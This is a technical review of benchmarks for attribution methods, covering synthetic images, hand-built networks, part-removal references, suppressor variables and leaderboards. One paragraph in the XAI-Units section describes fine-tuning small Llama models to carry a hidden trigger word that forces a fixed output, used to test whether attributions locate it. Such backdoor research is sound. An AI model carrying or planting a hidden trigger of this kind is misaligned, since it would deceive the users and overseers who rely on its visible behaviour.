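where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of shapes of the first and second kind. In one of their datasets, an image contains at most two of each. The label is then 0 only if there are no shapes of the first kind and at least one of the second. Changing the weight 0.5 to 0.1 would not change a single label, so even perfect accuracy can't reveal which weight the network learned. If an image has two shapes of the first kind, the network needs to notice only one.

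The argument is stronger for their regression tasks, where the network has to predict the weighted sum itself. If the number of each kind of shape varies independently, an accurate network has to respond to each kind in roughly the right proportion. That still doesn't establish which pixels of a shape the network uses.

They also checked the references against explanations from LIME, which they chose partly because it was widely used and had over 5,000 citations. This is circular, because the references are meant to test whether methods such as LIME are correct. When the same three researchers compared 13 methods, LIME's maps were among the furthest from the known answers.

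Zhou and colleagues have a better defence, which is to remove the other clues. They take photographs of two similar bird species and keep each label with probability $r$, flipping it otherwise. They then alter the photographs according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every image in one class. A network that doesn't use the alteration can expect an accuracy of at most

$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1 - r).$$

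With $r = 0.5$, the original photograph contains no information about the label, so a network that doesn't use the watermark can only guess. The chance of guessing at least 95% of 200 test images correctly is less than $10^{-43}$. A network with that accuracy must therefore be using the watermark.

They trained 100 networks this way, using watermarks, blurring, noise and changes in brightness or hue. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. None of the five attribution methods consistently placed nearly all of its attribution in the altered region. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% there when the region covered 40% of the image.

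This design ensures that the network's accuracy comes from the watermark, but the network may use only part of it. Zhou and colleagues allow for this by measuring the share of attribution inside the region, so a map isn't penalised for leaving part of the region blank. But recall, IoU and cosine similarity would penalise a correct map that marks only the part the network uses.

They also point out that a missing feature can be evidence. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, a network can recognise the second class by the empty top edge. The reference must therefore include every place a watermark could have been. Tjoa and Guan's reference for the plain round cell doesn't follow this principle. The plain cell differs from the barred one only in lacking a bar, but the reference gives 0.9 to the border, which both cells have, and only 0.4 to the empty middle.

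Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) conclude in *XAI-Units* that references from synthetic data are trustworthy only if researchers also build the network by hand. They do this for their tables of numbers, but for their images of shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds, they say only that a good method applied to a well-trained network "might" give the foreground higher scores.

In *BEAM*, Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027) call many earlier reference maps "guessed". They instead designed image networks with known pixel contributions. The attribution methods they tested failed to show when an image belonged to a class because a feature was absent. The methods also highlighted every instance of a concept when only some contributed to the output. For example, a map might highlight all eight tails when the network uses only four, and it would get a perfect score against a reference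 that marks all eight.

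## Reference values from interventions and hand-built networks

Researchers who design a synthetic image know which features a network could use, but not which ones it did use. To find out, they can remove part of the input and measure how far the trained network's score falls, or they can build a network by setting every weight by hand. The reference values then reflect the network as well as the image. But researchers still have to decide how to measure a feature's contribution, and that choice can determine which attribution method ranks highest.

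### Birds with removable parts

For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) drew cartoon birds from 4 kinds of beak, 3 of eyes, 4 of feet, 9 of tail and 6 of wings. They picked 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations at random as species. The dataset has 50,500 images, 500 of them for testing, with varied viewpoints, lighting and background objects.

Because a program renders each scene, it can render the same scene again without the tail and show whatever was behind it. The reference value of a part $S$ is the drop in the network's score:

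$$g_S = f(x) - f(x \setminus S).$$

A network that had never seen a bird without a tail might react to the novelty rather than the lost information. To prevent this, Hesse and colleagues removed zero to five parts at random from half of the training images. An incomplete bird can match several species, so they trained the network to give equal probability to every species that has all the remaining parts.

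Suppose a network gives a bird image a score of 10 for its species. The score falls to 7 without the beak, 4 without the wings, 9.8 without the feet, 9 without the eyes and 5 without the tail. The reference values are the sizes of these drops, which are 3, 6, 0.2, 1 and 5. A heatmap puts 20%, 30%, 10%, 5% and 35% of its total on the same parts. Hesse and colleagues would give this heatmap three scores, each between 0 and 1.

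Correctness measures how closely the heatmap's ranking of the parts matches the reference ranking. The heatmap swaps the wings with the tail and the eyes with the feet, so the rank correlation is $\rho = 0.8$ and the score is $(1 + \rho)/2 = 0.9$. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

Completeness uses a list of the parts that hold more than a certain percentage of the attribution. At 8%, the list is beak, wings, feet and tail. The list should include enough parts to identify the species. The prediction should stay the same if only the listed parts remain, and change if they are removed. The list should also leave out any part or background object whose removal lowers the score by less than 5%, so listing the feet counts as an error.

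Contrastivity tests whether the saliency map depends on the class. The test uses two other species, each of which shares two parts with the bird. The map for each species should assign more importance to the two parts that species shares with the bird than the map for the other species does. Guessing would score 0.5.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of method and network. Here are some of the results, in the order completeness / correctness / contrastivity:

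| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.95 / 0.67 / 0.92 | 0.86 / 0.59 / 0.98 | 0.88 / 0.65 / 0.91 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.91 / 0.75 / 0.93 | 0.74 / 0.55 / 0.78 | 0.81 / 0.70 / 0.48 |
| RISE | 0.79 / 0.73 / 0.83 | 0.70 / 0.56 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.79 / 0.75 |
| Input times gradient | 0.84 / 0.55 / 0.69 | 0.58 / 0.54 / 0.80 | 0.54 / 0.51 / 0.67 |
| LRP for transformers | – | – | 0.90 / 0.74 / 0.95 |

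RISE covers the input with many random masks and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the score high.

Most methods were much better at finding the important parts than at putting them in order. A correctness of 0.55 means a rank correlation of only 0.10. However, the score also penalizes misordering parts that hardly matter. If a network needs only two of the five parts, the other three have values near zero, yet reversing their order cuts the score from 1 to 0.8.

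BagNet, which adds up evidence from small image patches and so has a built-in heatmap, had the best average (0.90). Hesse and colleagues suggest that it did well because it processes pixels more independently. Independent processing also suits the reference, which removes one part at a time. They acknowledge that removing parts this way assumes a simplified model in which each part acts separately. If either the wings or the tail is enough to identify the species, removing just one may change the output little, leaving both with values near zero.

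LIME's average score depended heavily on the scoring rules. Its completeness was between 0.86 and 0.91, but its average was only about 0.3 because Hesse and colleagues treated its maps as binary and entered zeros for the other two scores. LIME computes a coefficient for every patch, so they could have ranked the parts by those coefficients.

Researchers still use the dataset to test new attribution methods, as Myana and colleagues and *ConEx* (2026) did. According to Myana and colleagues, the protocol sets the percentage for the list of important parts by trying values from 1% to 50% and keeping the one with the best trade-off between the completeness checks. Someone with an ordinary network and no removable parts couldn't tune the list this way, so the completeness scores are a best case.

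### Silhouettes, outlines and tables

In their 2026 framework, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the removal approach to other kinds of data. They argue that it works even for an inaccurate network, because the reference records what that network does. This is an advantage over planted features.

They first turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes. Some species differed only in colour, which left 47 classes. A ResNet50 classified them with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.89. To remove a part, they set its pixels to zero. These are the average results for SIM, AUC and KL, the scores they borrowed from gaze research:

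| Method | SIM | AUC | KL (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 1.217 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 1.551 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 1.915 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | 1.895 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 1.905 |

LIME scores best on AUC and KL but worst on SIM. KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values by fitting a linear model much as LIME does, comes second on AUC and KL. Both methods score whole superpixels, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that this separates the bird from the background but doesn't identify the right part of the bird.

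They attribute the low AUC of the gradient maps to a penalty for favouring the centre of the image. That seems doubtful, because if the negatives come from random places across the image, a map that favours the centre is not penalised when the bird is there. Sparsity is a more likely cause, because most pixels in a sparse map are tied at or near zero, and ties push the AUC towards 0.5.

The SIM averages are also hard to interpret. For the three gradient-based methods, the standard deviation is about 0.43. A score between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.38 can't have a standard deviation above 0.49, so most images must have scored close to 0 or close to 1. Yet the plain gradient's AUC stayed within a few hundredths of 0.5 on most images, which means it ranked pixels no better than chance. A map can match its reference almost perfectly and still rank at chance level only if the reference itself is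 nearly flat. Some of the references may therefore have been empty or uniform. (The standard deviation printed for KernelSHAP's SIM is 1.210, which is impossible. The same number appears beside its KL score, so it is probably a copying error.)

Setting pixels to zero is also a less natural intervention than rendering the bird again. If the eye lies inside the head, a silhouette without the eye should have a solid head. Zeroing the eye's pixels leaves a hole instead, and the network may react to the hole.

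For time series, they traced the edge of each silhouette and recorded its distance from the centre at up to 1,251 steps. They removed parts from the picture before tracing the new outline. The classifier was much weaker on these series, with an F1 score of 0.63.

| Method | SIM | AUC | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.522 | 0.709 | 0.790 |
| LIME | 0.442 | 0.646 | 0.907 |
| T-SHAP, sliding window | 0.424 | 0.490 | 1.055 |
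| T-SHAP, regions of interest | 0.386 | 0.490 | 1.784 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.007 | 0.500 | 5.315 |

RISE did best on all three scores. It hides whole stretches of the series at once, similar to how the reference removes a whole wing. KernelSHAP treated every step as a separate feature, and its maps had almost nothing in common with the reference.

Removing a part can also shift the rest of the series. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues kept the centre fixed so that positions would line up before and after the removal. This keeps the distances comparable, but not necessarily the positions. If a tail takes up 200 steps of the outline and the cut across the body takes up 40, every later point comes 160 steps earlier. The drop in the score then partly measures this shift.

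### A reference that is nearly a gradient

For tables, they used three features, each with a value between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. The label is 1 if

$$0.5\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right) > 0.6.$$

The plain gradient scored a SIM of 0.980. LORE, which derives its explanations from rules, was next at 0.784. Integrated gradients scored 0.642, DeepLIFT 0.636, KernelSHAP 0.601 and LIME 0.560.

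The gradient's success follows largely from the reference. A number in a table has no background behind it to reveal, so Miró-Nicolau and colleagues didn't remove the feature. They lowered it by one step, $h = 0.01$, and recorded the change. For a step that small,

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x - h e_j) \approx h\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j},$$

where $e_j$ indicates that only feature $j$ changes. SIM scales both maps to a total of 1, so the factor $h$ cancels and the reference is almost the same as the gradient.

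To see how much depends on the size of the step, take the sum of sines itself as the model and the input (0.9, 0.5, 0.5). The first sine has almost levelled off at 0.9, so lowering $x_1$ by one step changes little. The three features get 24%, 51% and 26% of the total. Setting each feature to 0 instead gives 65%, 23% and 12%, and the first feature is now the most important. The SIM scores reverse as well:

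| Reference | Gradient | Integrated gradients from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower each feature by 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Set each feature to 0 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

Both references come from interventions on the same model, and both are correct, but one gives the effect of slightly decreasing the feature and the other the effect of removing it entirely. In the actual experiment, the methods that measure from a baseline of zero (integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP) all scored between 0.60 and 0.65. They may have correctly estimated the effect of removing the feature, which is not the effect they were scored on.

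*Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) addresses a similar overlap on FunnyBirds. One of the scores it tests is built from the same part-removal contrast as the dataset's reference, so close agreement between the two would prove little. Its main comparison therefore uses interventions that were not used to build the score, such as painting over a part or replacing its texture. Other benchmarks could take the same precaution, since a method that predicts only one kind of intervention may just be reproducing it.

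### A network built to count colours

Removal treats the network as a black box, whereas Zhang and colleagues set the weights of their main network by hand. This network has to name the most common colour in an image. Each image has four patches in different colours on a dark grey background.

The network starts by recognising exact numbers. For a whole number $x$, the expression

$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x - i) - \text{ReLU}(x - i - 1)\big)$$

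is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. Subtracting two of these gives a detector for a single number:

$$I_N(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big).$$

With $N = 5$, an input of 4 gives 0 − 0 = 0, an input of 5 gives 1 − 0 = 1, and an input of 6 gives 1 − 1 = 0. A pixel has three such numbers, for red, green and blue, and the network combines three detectors to recognise the colour $(R, G, B)$:

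$$C(r,g,b) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big).$$

This is 1 only if all three match. Convolutional layers then count the matching pixels for each colour. These counts are the class scores, which pass through a softmax.

The reference map assigns +1 to every pixel of the winning colour, −1 to every pixel of the other three colours and 0 to the background. The network counts each pixel of a colour equally, so we know it uses the whole patch, not only a corner.

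Zhang and colleagues also wanted the network to behave unpredictably on unfamiliar input, as trained networks often do. To do this, they added channels that switch on for any colour other than the four patch colours and the background, and connected these channels at random to the part of the network that does the counting.

They counted a method as failing if its F1 score against the reference was below 0.5. For several methods, the result depended on a setting:

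| Method | Fails with | Passes with |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | black baseline | the true background as baseline |
| Occlusion (hiding small squares) | black squares | squares in the background colour |
| LIME | Felzenszwalb superpixels | superpixels from Quickshift or SAM |
| DeepSHAP | positive and negative pixels scored separately | signs ignored |

Grad-CAM also passed, but only for positive pixels and against a smoothed reference, which Zhang and colleagues used to be fair to coarse maps.

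The true background is (20, 20, 20), which looks almost the same to a person as black, (0, 0, 0). But black is not among this network's usual input colours, and it switches on the random channels. With a real photograph, nobody can look up the right baseline.

DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the coloured pixels but often confused evidence for the winning colour with evidence against it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that DeepSHAP is bad at making this distinction. But they ran it with the black baseline, which also made integrated gradients fail, so the baseline may have caused the errors. A second run with the true background would show whether it did.

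Even in this network, other references are possible. Suppose the four colours have 300, 290, 200 and 100 pixels. The reference gives −1 to each pixel of the second and third colours. But after the softmax, one more pixel of the third colour affects the winner's probability only about $e^{-90}$ times as much as one more pixel of the second. A method that explains the probability should therefore attribute almost nothing to the third colour. The weights determine the effect of every change, but researchers still have to choose whether to explain the counts or the probability.

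Zhang and colleagues then used the network to check the usual tests that insert or delete pixels. They ranked eight attribution methods by these tests and compared each ranking with the one from the positive part of the reference. The table gives the rank correlations:

| Random channels | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Off | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

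Sensitivity-N removes random sets of pixels instead of removing them in order of rank. With the random channels on, the insertion ranking was unrelated to the reference. Zhang and colleagues chose how strongly the network reacts to unfamiliar colours, so the size of the effect may differ in trained networks. But the result shows that an insertion test can fail completely when the replacement colour is unfamiliar.

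A second hand-built network counts white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder when that count is divided by 30. Black is the correct baseline for this task. LRP, DeepSHAP and integrated gradients marked nearly all the white pixels and almost nothing else. Versions of the three tests adapted to this task agreed with the reference almost perfectly (0.94, 0.98 and 1.00).

### Unit tests for attribution methods

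In XAI-Units, Lee and colleagues built much smaller networks that each isolate one kind of behaviour. They compare this approach to unit testing in software, where programmers check one function at a time. The simplest network computes a weighted sum, and every method was correct or nearly correct on it.

Their most useful result came from a network with irrelevant features. These features add the same amount to the score of every class, so the softmax cancels them and they should get no attribution. DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9, while the other methods had an error of zero. Lee and colleagues traced the error to Captum, a popular software library, which applied a normalisation step to the probabilities instead of the class scores, as the original paper specifies. Correcting this reduced the error to zero. On a trained network, researchers might well have blamed the network or the method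 for the error.

Two other tests show how the choice of reference can determine which explanation method scores best. In the conflict test, a category can cancel the effect of a number. In Lee and colleagues' example, a normal temperature is no longer reassuring if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. In the interaction test, a category changes the weight of a number, as when salary affects credit scores more in some age groups than in others.

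To get the reference values, they set the number and the category to 0 one after the other and recorded the change each time. The order matters. Suppose that in the conflict test the number is 3 and the category cancels it, so the score is 0. In the interaction test, the number is 2 and the category raises its weight from 1 to 3, so the score is 6. Here are the values for the number and the category, in that order:

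| Test | Category removed first | Number removed first | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 3, −3 | 0, 0 | 1.5, −1.5 |
| Interaction | 2, 4 | 6, 0 | 4, 2 |

Lee and colleagues removed the category first in the conflict test and the number first in the interaction test. In the conflict test, the gradient-based methods assigned zero to both features, because the cancelling category had switched off the units that carry the gradient, and their error was 0.175. Shapley value sampling, which estimates an average over all possible orders, had the lowest error, 0.055. In the interaction test, the gradient-based methods had no error, and Shapley value sampling had an error of 0.073.

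If Lee and colleagues had reversed the order in both tests, the correct values in the conflict test would have been 0 and 0. The gradient-based methods would then have scored best in that test but lost their perfect score in the interaction test. Lee and colleagues give a plausible explanation of why gradients vanish when features conflict, but whether vanishing is a mistake depends on the order.

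The test for "pertinent negatives" has a more serious problem. These are features whose absence matters, such as a heart rate of zero. Lee and colleagues write that a good method should give such a feature a nonzero attribution, but their printed formula for the reference sets the feature to zero and records the change. If the feature is already zero, nothing changes and its reference value is zero. Read literally, the test therefore gives a perfect score to a method that assigns these features zero attribution. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling all had an error of 0.000 on this test, probably because they also use zero as their baseline.

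For networks that compute a logical AND, they used a different definition, which divided the change equally among all the inputs that would have to flip. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT matched these reference values exactly, while KernelSHAP had an error of 0.355.

### What hand-built networks leave out

Zhang and colleagues use their network only to rule methods out. If developers claim that a method suits any network of a certain kind, one counterexample refutes the claim. A method that passes could still fail on another network. This reasoning is sound, but users care about the networks they train, and a method can fail on a hand-built network for reasons that rarely arise in a trained one.

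In the conflict test, for example, the error of integrated gradients fell from 0.175 on the hand-built network to 0.060 on networks trained to do the same task, and that of DeepLIFT fell from 0.175 to 0.061. The hand-built network puts all the cancellation in one place. Lee and colleagues suspect that a trained network spreads it over many units, so that some of the gradient survives. The trained networks were not perfectly accurate, so the reference may fit them less well, but that would probably increase the error.

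A method can also do worse on trained networks than on hand-built ones. For networks with very steep slopes, Lee and colleagues had no reference values, so they measured how much the attributions changed when the input changed slightly. Input times gradient scored 1.9 on the hand-built networks and 96.6 on the trained ones (lower is better). A developer who tested only the hand-built networks would have badly underestimated how sensitive the attributions were to small input changes.

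Hand-built networks are also limited in size. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that translates short human-readable programs into transformer weights. Its developers expected that nobody would ever compile a full language model this way. Zhang and colleagues likewise covered only convolutional and simple feed-forward networks.

For their text test, Lee and colleagues therefore switched to training. They fine-tuned two versions of a small Llama model to answer with a single Chinese character whenever the word "Bumfuzzle" appears in the prompt, and both did so every time. In the more aggressively trained version, removing one token at a time put all the attribution on the trigger word, for a score of 1.000. In the gentler version, the same method scored 0.078. The planted word was therefore no longer a reliable guide to the attributions, and nobody can tell which result is faithful by inspecting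 the weights of a trained language model.

### Features inside a language model

Researchers also apply attribution methods to the internal features of language models, where interventions are again the main source of reference values. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks GPT-2 Small's activations down into 32,768 features, few of which are active at once. They trained small classifiers to predict from these features whether a film review is positive, and used SHAP and other methods to attribute their predictions to individual features.

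For a known answer, they made pairs of sentences that differ in one respect. In one set, they deleted the only positive or negative word from a sentence. In the other, they added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to the end of a neutral sentence. They took the features whose activation changed as the correct answer and checked whether the attributions ranked these above randomly chosen features. The table gives the AUC over 100 pairs, where 0.5 is chance:

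| Method | Word removed | Clause inserted |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP for the individual sentence | 0.520 | 0.792 |
| SHAP averaged over many sentences | 0.509 | 0.792 |
| Classifier weights | 0.503 | 0.610 |

GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word moved in the expected direction in 77% of the removals and 70% of the insertions. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that attribution methods detect the presence of an influence more reliably than its absence. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

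The position of the edit may explain the difference just as well. They read the activations at the last word of the sentence, which is always part of the inserted clause, whereas a deleted word can be anywhere. The clause also adds at least three words, so some of the changed features may have nothing to do with sentiment. Running the inserted pairs in reverse, with the clause's deletion as the edit, could separate these explanations because the position would be the same in both directions.

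In a separate test, they changed one feature at a time in GPT-2 and measured the effect on the same preference. With the nonlinear classifier, the attribution methods agreed fairly well with each other, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. But their correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.20 to 0.28, and the methods did not predict the direction of the effects. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

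The attributions explain the small classifier, while the interventions measure GPT-2 itself, so a mismatch between them doesn't show that the attribution methods misdescribed the classifier. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison deliberately, because they wanted to know which features matter in the language model. But a classifier can rely on a feature that GPT-2 hardly uses to predict the next word, and a faithful explanation of the classifier would then disagree with the reference. Measuring the classifier's response to the same interventions would show how much of the gap comes from the attribution methods and how much from comparing two different models.

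## Correlated backgrounds and two definitions of an important pixel

In most of the artificial images described so far, the background is unrelated to the object, so it can't help a network much. In real images, the object and background often share properties such as lighting, and a network can use the background to correct for them. Researchers disagree about whether a correct heatmap should then mark the background.

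### A feature that helps without being informative

Suppose a sensor records a signal $s$, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, plus some noise $d$. Another sensor picks up only the noise:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

The best linear model is $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$, which equals $s$ and is always right. It gives $x_2$ a weight of −1, although $x_2$ has the same distribution in both classes. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable because it is unrelated to the label by itself but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, a model that uses only $x_1$ is right 69% of the time, and one that uses only $x_2$ is right 50%.

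For an input with $s = 1$ and $d = 3$, the features are 4 and 3, and input times gradient assigns them scores of 4 and −3. If the second sensor instead picks up the noise at a tenth of its strength, the best model is $x_1 - 10x_2$, and a gradient map marks the suppressor ten times as strongly as the informative feature.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical example. A patient's blood glucose depends on diabetes ($Y$ is 1 or 0), on the carbohydrates $C$ in the patient's breakfast, and on random variation $U$:

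$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U.$$

In this model, breakfast is unrelated to who has diabetes, but it changes what a glucose reading means. With their numbers, a reading of 130 implies a 99% chance of diabetes if $C$ was 20, and less than 0.1% if $C$ was 100. A large breakfast therefore counts as evidence against diabetes in the Shapley values, and a careless reader might conclude that it protects against the disease.

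### The case for leaving the suppressor out

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, propose a requirement they call the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives importance only to features that are statistically associated with the label. By this standard, marking $x_2$ as important is a false positive.

Their best argument is that people already read heatmaps this way. A radiologist will take a marked patch of tissue for a sign of disease, and a biologist will follow up a marked gene. If the patch or gene is only a suppressor, both are wasting their time. They also question whether the model "uses" $x_2$ in any ordinary sense, since it subtracts the noise so that the noise won't affect the output.

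Misreading a suppressor can do harm. Suppose a hiring test measures ability plus a bias against one group, and a model uses group membership to subtract the bias. A faithful heatmap would mark group membership, and a regulator who saw this and ordered the attribute removed would restore the bias. *Feature salience* (2026) similarly argues that if a network uses a watermark in photographs only to cancel it out, "correcting" the network might needlessly reduce its performance.

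Deletion tests can't show which definition is right. Setting $x_2$ to 0 cuts the model's accuracy from 100% to 69%, so a deletion test scores a method higher for marking $x_2$ as important. Haufe and colleagues consider this a flaw in the tests, but someone who wants to know what the model depends on would consider it a strength.

### The case for marking it

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) treat an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output, and distinguish an object's real features from the numbers the algorithm receives. If the input $x_2$ changes from 3 to 2 while $x_1$ stays at 4, the score rises from 1 to 2, so $x_2$ matters.

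This distinction explains much of the disagreement. If the noise changes, both sensors change together and the score stays the same, but if only the number $x_2$ changes, so does the score. Haufe and colleagues are thinking of changes in the world when they call a model like this one invariant to its suppressor, whereas Janzing and colleagues are thinking of changes to the input.

Leaving $x_2$ out of the heatmap would also hide a weakness. Accuracy falls to 69% if the second sensor breaks and reports 0, and to 64% if it reports unrelated noise of the same size.

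Using associations can also credit a feature that the model ignores. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, the model is $f(x) = x_1$, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. Both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the input (1, 1), Shapley values based on conditional expectations give each feature ¼. Shapley values based on interventions give $x_1$ the full ½ and $x_2$ nothing.

The intervention approach also has a problem, because it tests the model on inputs that can't occur. In the sensor example, replacing (4, 3) with (4, 0) implies a signal of 4, but the signal is always 1 or −1. Sarpong and Commey describe this objection from work on risk management, where highly correlated features can receive implausibly large attributions.

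### Which definition for which purpose

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, define several ways for a feature to be irrelevant and argue that none is correct in general. Here is how four of their definitions classify three kinds of feature:

| Is the feature relevant? | Suppressor | One of two ±1 features whose product is the label | Unused copy of a used feature |
|---|---|---|---|
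| Functional: changing it alone can change the output | yes | yes | no |
| Marginal: it is associated with the label by itself | no | no | yes |
| Conditional: it adds information to the other features | yes | yes | no |
| Risk-based: the best possible model does worse without it | yes | yes | no |

The middle column is a problem for the association property. If the label is the product of two features that are each 1 or −1 at random, neither feature alone predicts the label, but together they determine it. The marginal definition excludes both features and the suppressor, and the conditional definition includes all three.

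Martin and Haufe acknowledge that looking at one feature at a time is not enough. (The argument fails for their printed example, which uses features of 0 and 1, because learning that one feature is 1 raises the chance that the product is 1 from ¼ to ½.) They propose measuring a feature's association with the label while setting the other features instead of observing them. Setting the glucose value breaks its link to breakfast, so breakfast gets no importance. But this requires a diagram of what causes what in the data, which nobody has for the pixels of a photograph.

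In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show how the choice between definitions can depend on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, then changed each applicant's most important features to the average. Changing the features chosen by interventional Shapley values lowered the predicted risk much more than changing those chosen by conditional ones. In another experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional values identified more of the 40 because they spread credit to correlated genes that the model had left out. However, conditional values can also mark suppressors, so they don't have the association property.

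A rejected loan applicant, a developer looking for weak points and an engineer removing unused inputs all need the functional definition. A scientist looking for signs of a disease needs the one based on association. The regulator in the hiring example needs both, because only then can they see that the model uses group membership to remove a bias. Haufe and colleagues accept that no single explanation can serve all these people.

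### Tetrominoes on smooth backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built a benchmark to measure how often attribution methods mark suppressors. Each dataset has 40,000 greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels, which contain tetrominoes (the four-block shapes from Tetris) on a noisy background. In the additive version, an image is

$$x = \alpha \cdot \text{shape} + (1 - \alpha)\cdot \text{background},$$

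where $\alpha$ sets how visible the shape is. There are four tasks:

- **LIN:** a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background.
- **MULT:** the same shapes, multiplied with the background.
- **RIGID:** a T or an L in a random position and rotation.
- **XOR:** both shapes in every image, with the class depending on whether they have the same sign or opposite signs.

The background is white noise (independent for each pixel), smoothed noise or an ImageNet photograph. The smoothing filter has a standard deviation of 10 pixels, so the noise at two points five pixels apart has a correlation of about 0.94. Smoothing creates suppressors because a pixel just outside the shape then contains nearly the same noise as one inside it, and a network can subtract one from the other to cancel most of the noise.

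The accuracy figures suggest that the networks did something like this. In the LIN task, a linear model reached 89.7% on white noise with $\alpha = 0.03$ and 100% on smoothed noise, although the shapes were fainter in the smoothed noise ($\alpha = 0.02$).

Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. The reference map contains only the shapes. Scores were usually worse on smoothed backgrounds than on white noise, and the effect on relevance mass was strongest in the RIGID task. On smoothed backgrounds, a Laplace filter (a simple edge detector) beat nearly all the methods in the RIGID and XOR tasks.

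Clark and colleagues attribute the lower scores to suppressors and treat them as failures of the methods. But if a network subtracts the surrounding pixels, a faithful map has to mark them and will score badly for doing so. The scoring is lenient towards maps that omit part of a shape, because a network may use only part of it, but it makes no similar allowance for networks that use more than the shape. The success of the Laplace filter is also a reason for caution, because an edge detector uses no information from the network and can easily find sharp shapes on a smooth background.

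The XOR task also doesn't fit the association property. Each shape is positive or negative equally often in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the label. Clark and colleagues count the shapes as important anyway, because their rule also admits features that determine the label by construction. This is sensible, but it makes the reference depend on the designers' knowledge of the task rather than on a statistical test of each pixel.

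### Artificial lesions and a public leaderboard

*EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype website for running such tests. Researchers download a dataset and a trained network, upload the code of their attribution method, and get a place on a leaderboard. The site keeps the test images and reference maps private and scores methods by relevance mass, rank accuracy and earth mover's distance. At the time, the team had tested the prototype only with XAI-TRIS.

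Another planned dataset uses brain scans of 1,007 healthy adults. A program adds three to five artificial lesions to each slice, and the network has to tell round lesions from irregular ones. The surrounding brain tissue can act as a suppressor because it helps a network estimate how the tissue under a lesion would have looked. A further dataset closely resembles the sensor example. Its images are 8 by 8 pixels. The signal pattern has two blobs on the left, the distractor has two at the top, and they overlap in the top left corner. The top right blob contains no signal, but a network can use it to remove the distractor from the top left corner.

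The EXACT team writes that, for a fair comparison between a network's heatmap and the reference, the network should ideally learn only the patterns that distinguish the classes. They add that in practice networks also use suppressors. The leaderboard is therefore a reasonable guide to which methods find informative pixels, but a poor guide to what a network relies on.

### PatternLocal

In 2014, Haufe and other researchers proposed a correction for linear models that shows each feature's covariance with the model's output instead of its weight. In the sensor example, the output is $s$. The covariance of $x_1 = s + d$ with $s$ is 1, and that of $x_2 = d$ with $s$ is 0, so the suppressor $x_2$ no longer appears important.

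Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend this to other models with a method called PatternLocal. It first fits a linear model with weights $w$ around the input in question, for example with LIME. It then applies this linear model to the training data to get outputs $\tilde y = w^\top x$, and gives more weight to training examples that resemble the input. The importance of feature $j$ is

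$$a_j = \frac{\text{Cov}(x_j, \tilde y)}{\text{Var}(\tilde y) + \lambda},$$

where both quantities use those weights and $\lambda$ keeps the result stable.

They illustrate it with $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, where the label is the sign of $s_1 s_2$. The best model computes $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$. If $s_1 = 1$, $s_2 = 2$ and $d = 3$, its gradient is (2, 1, −1). PatternLocal turns this into values proportional to (2, 1, 0), so the suppressor $x_3$ gets zero importance.

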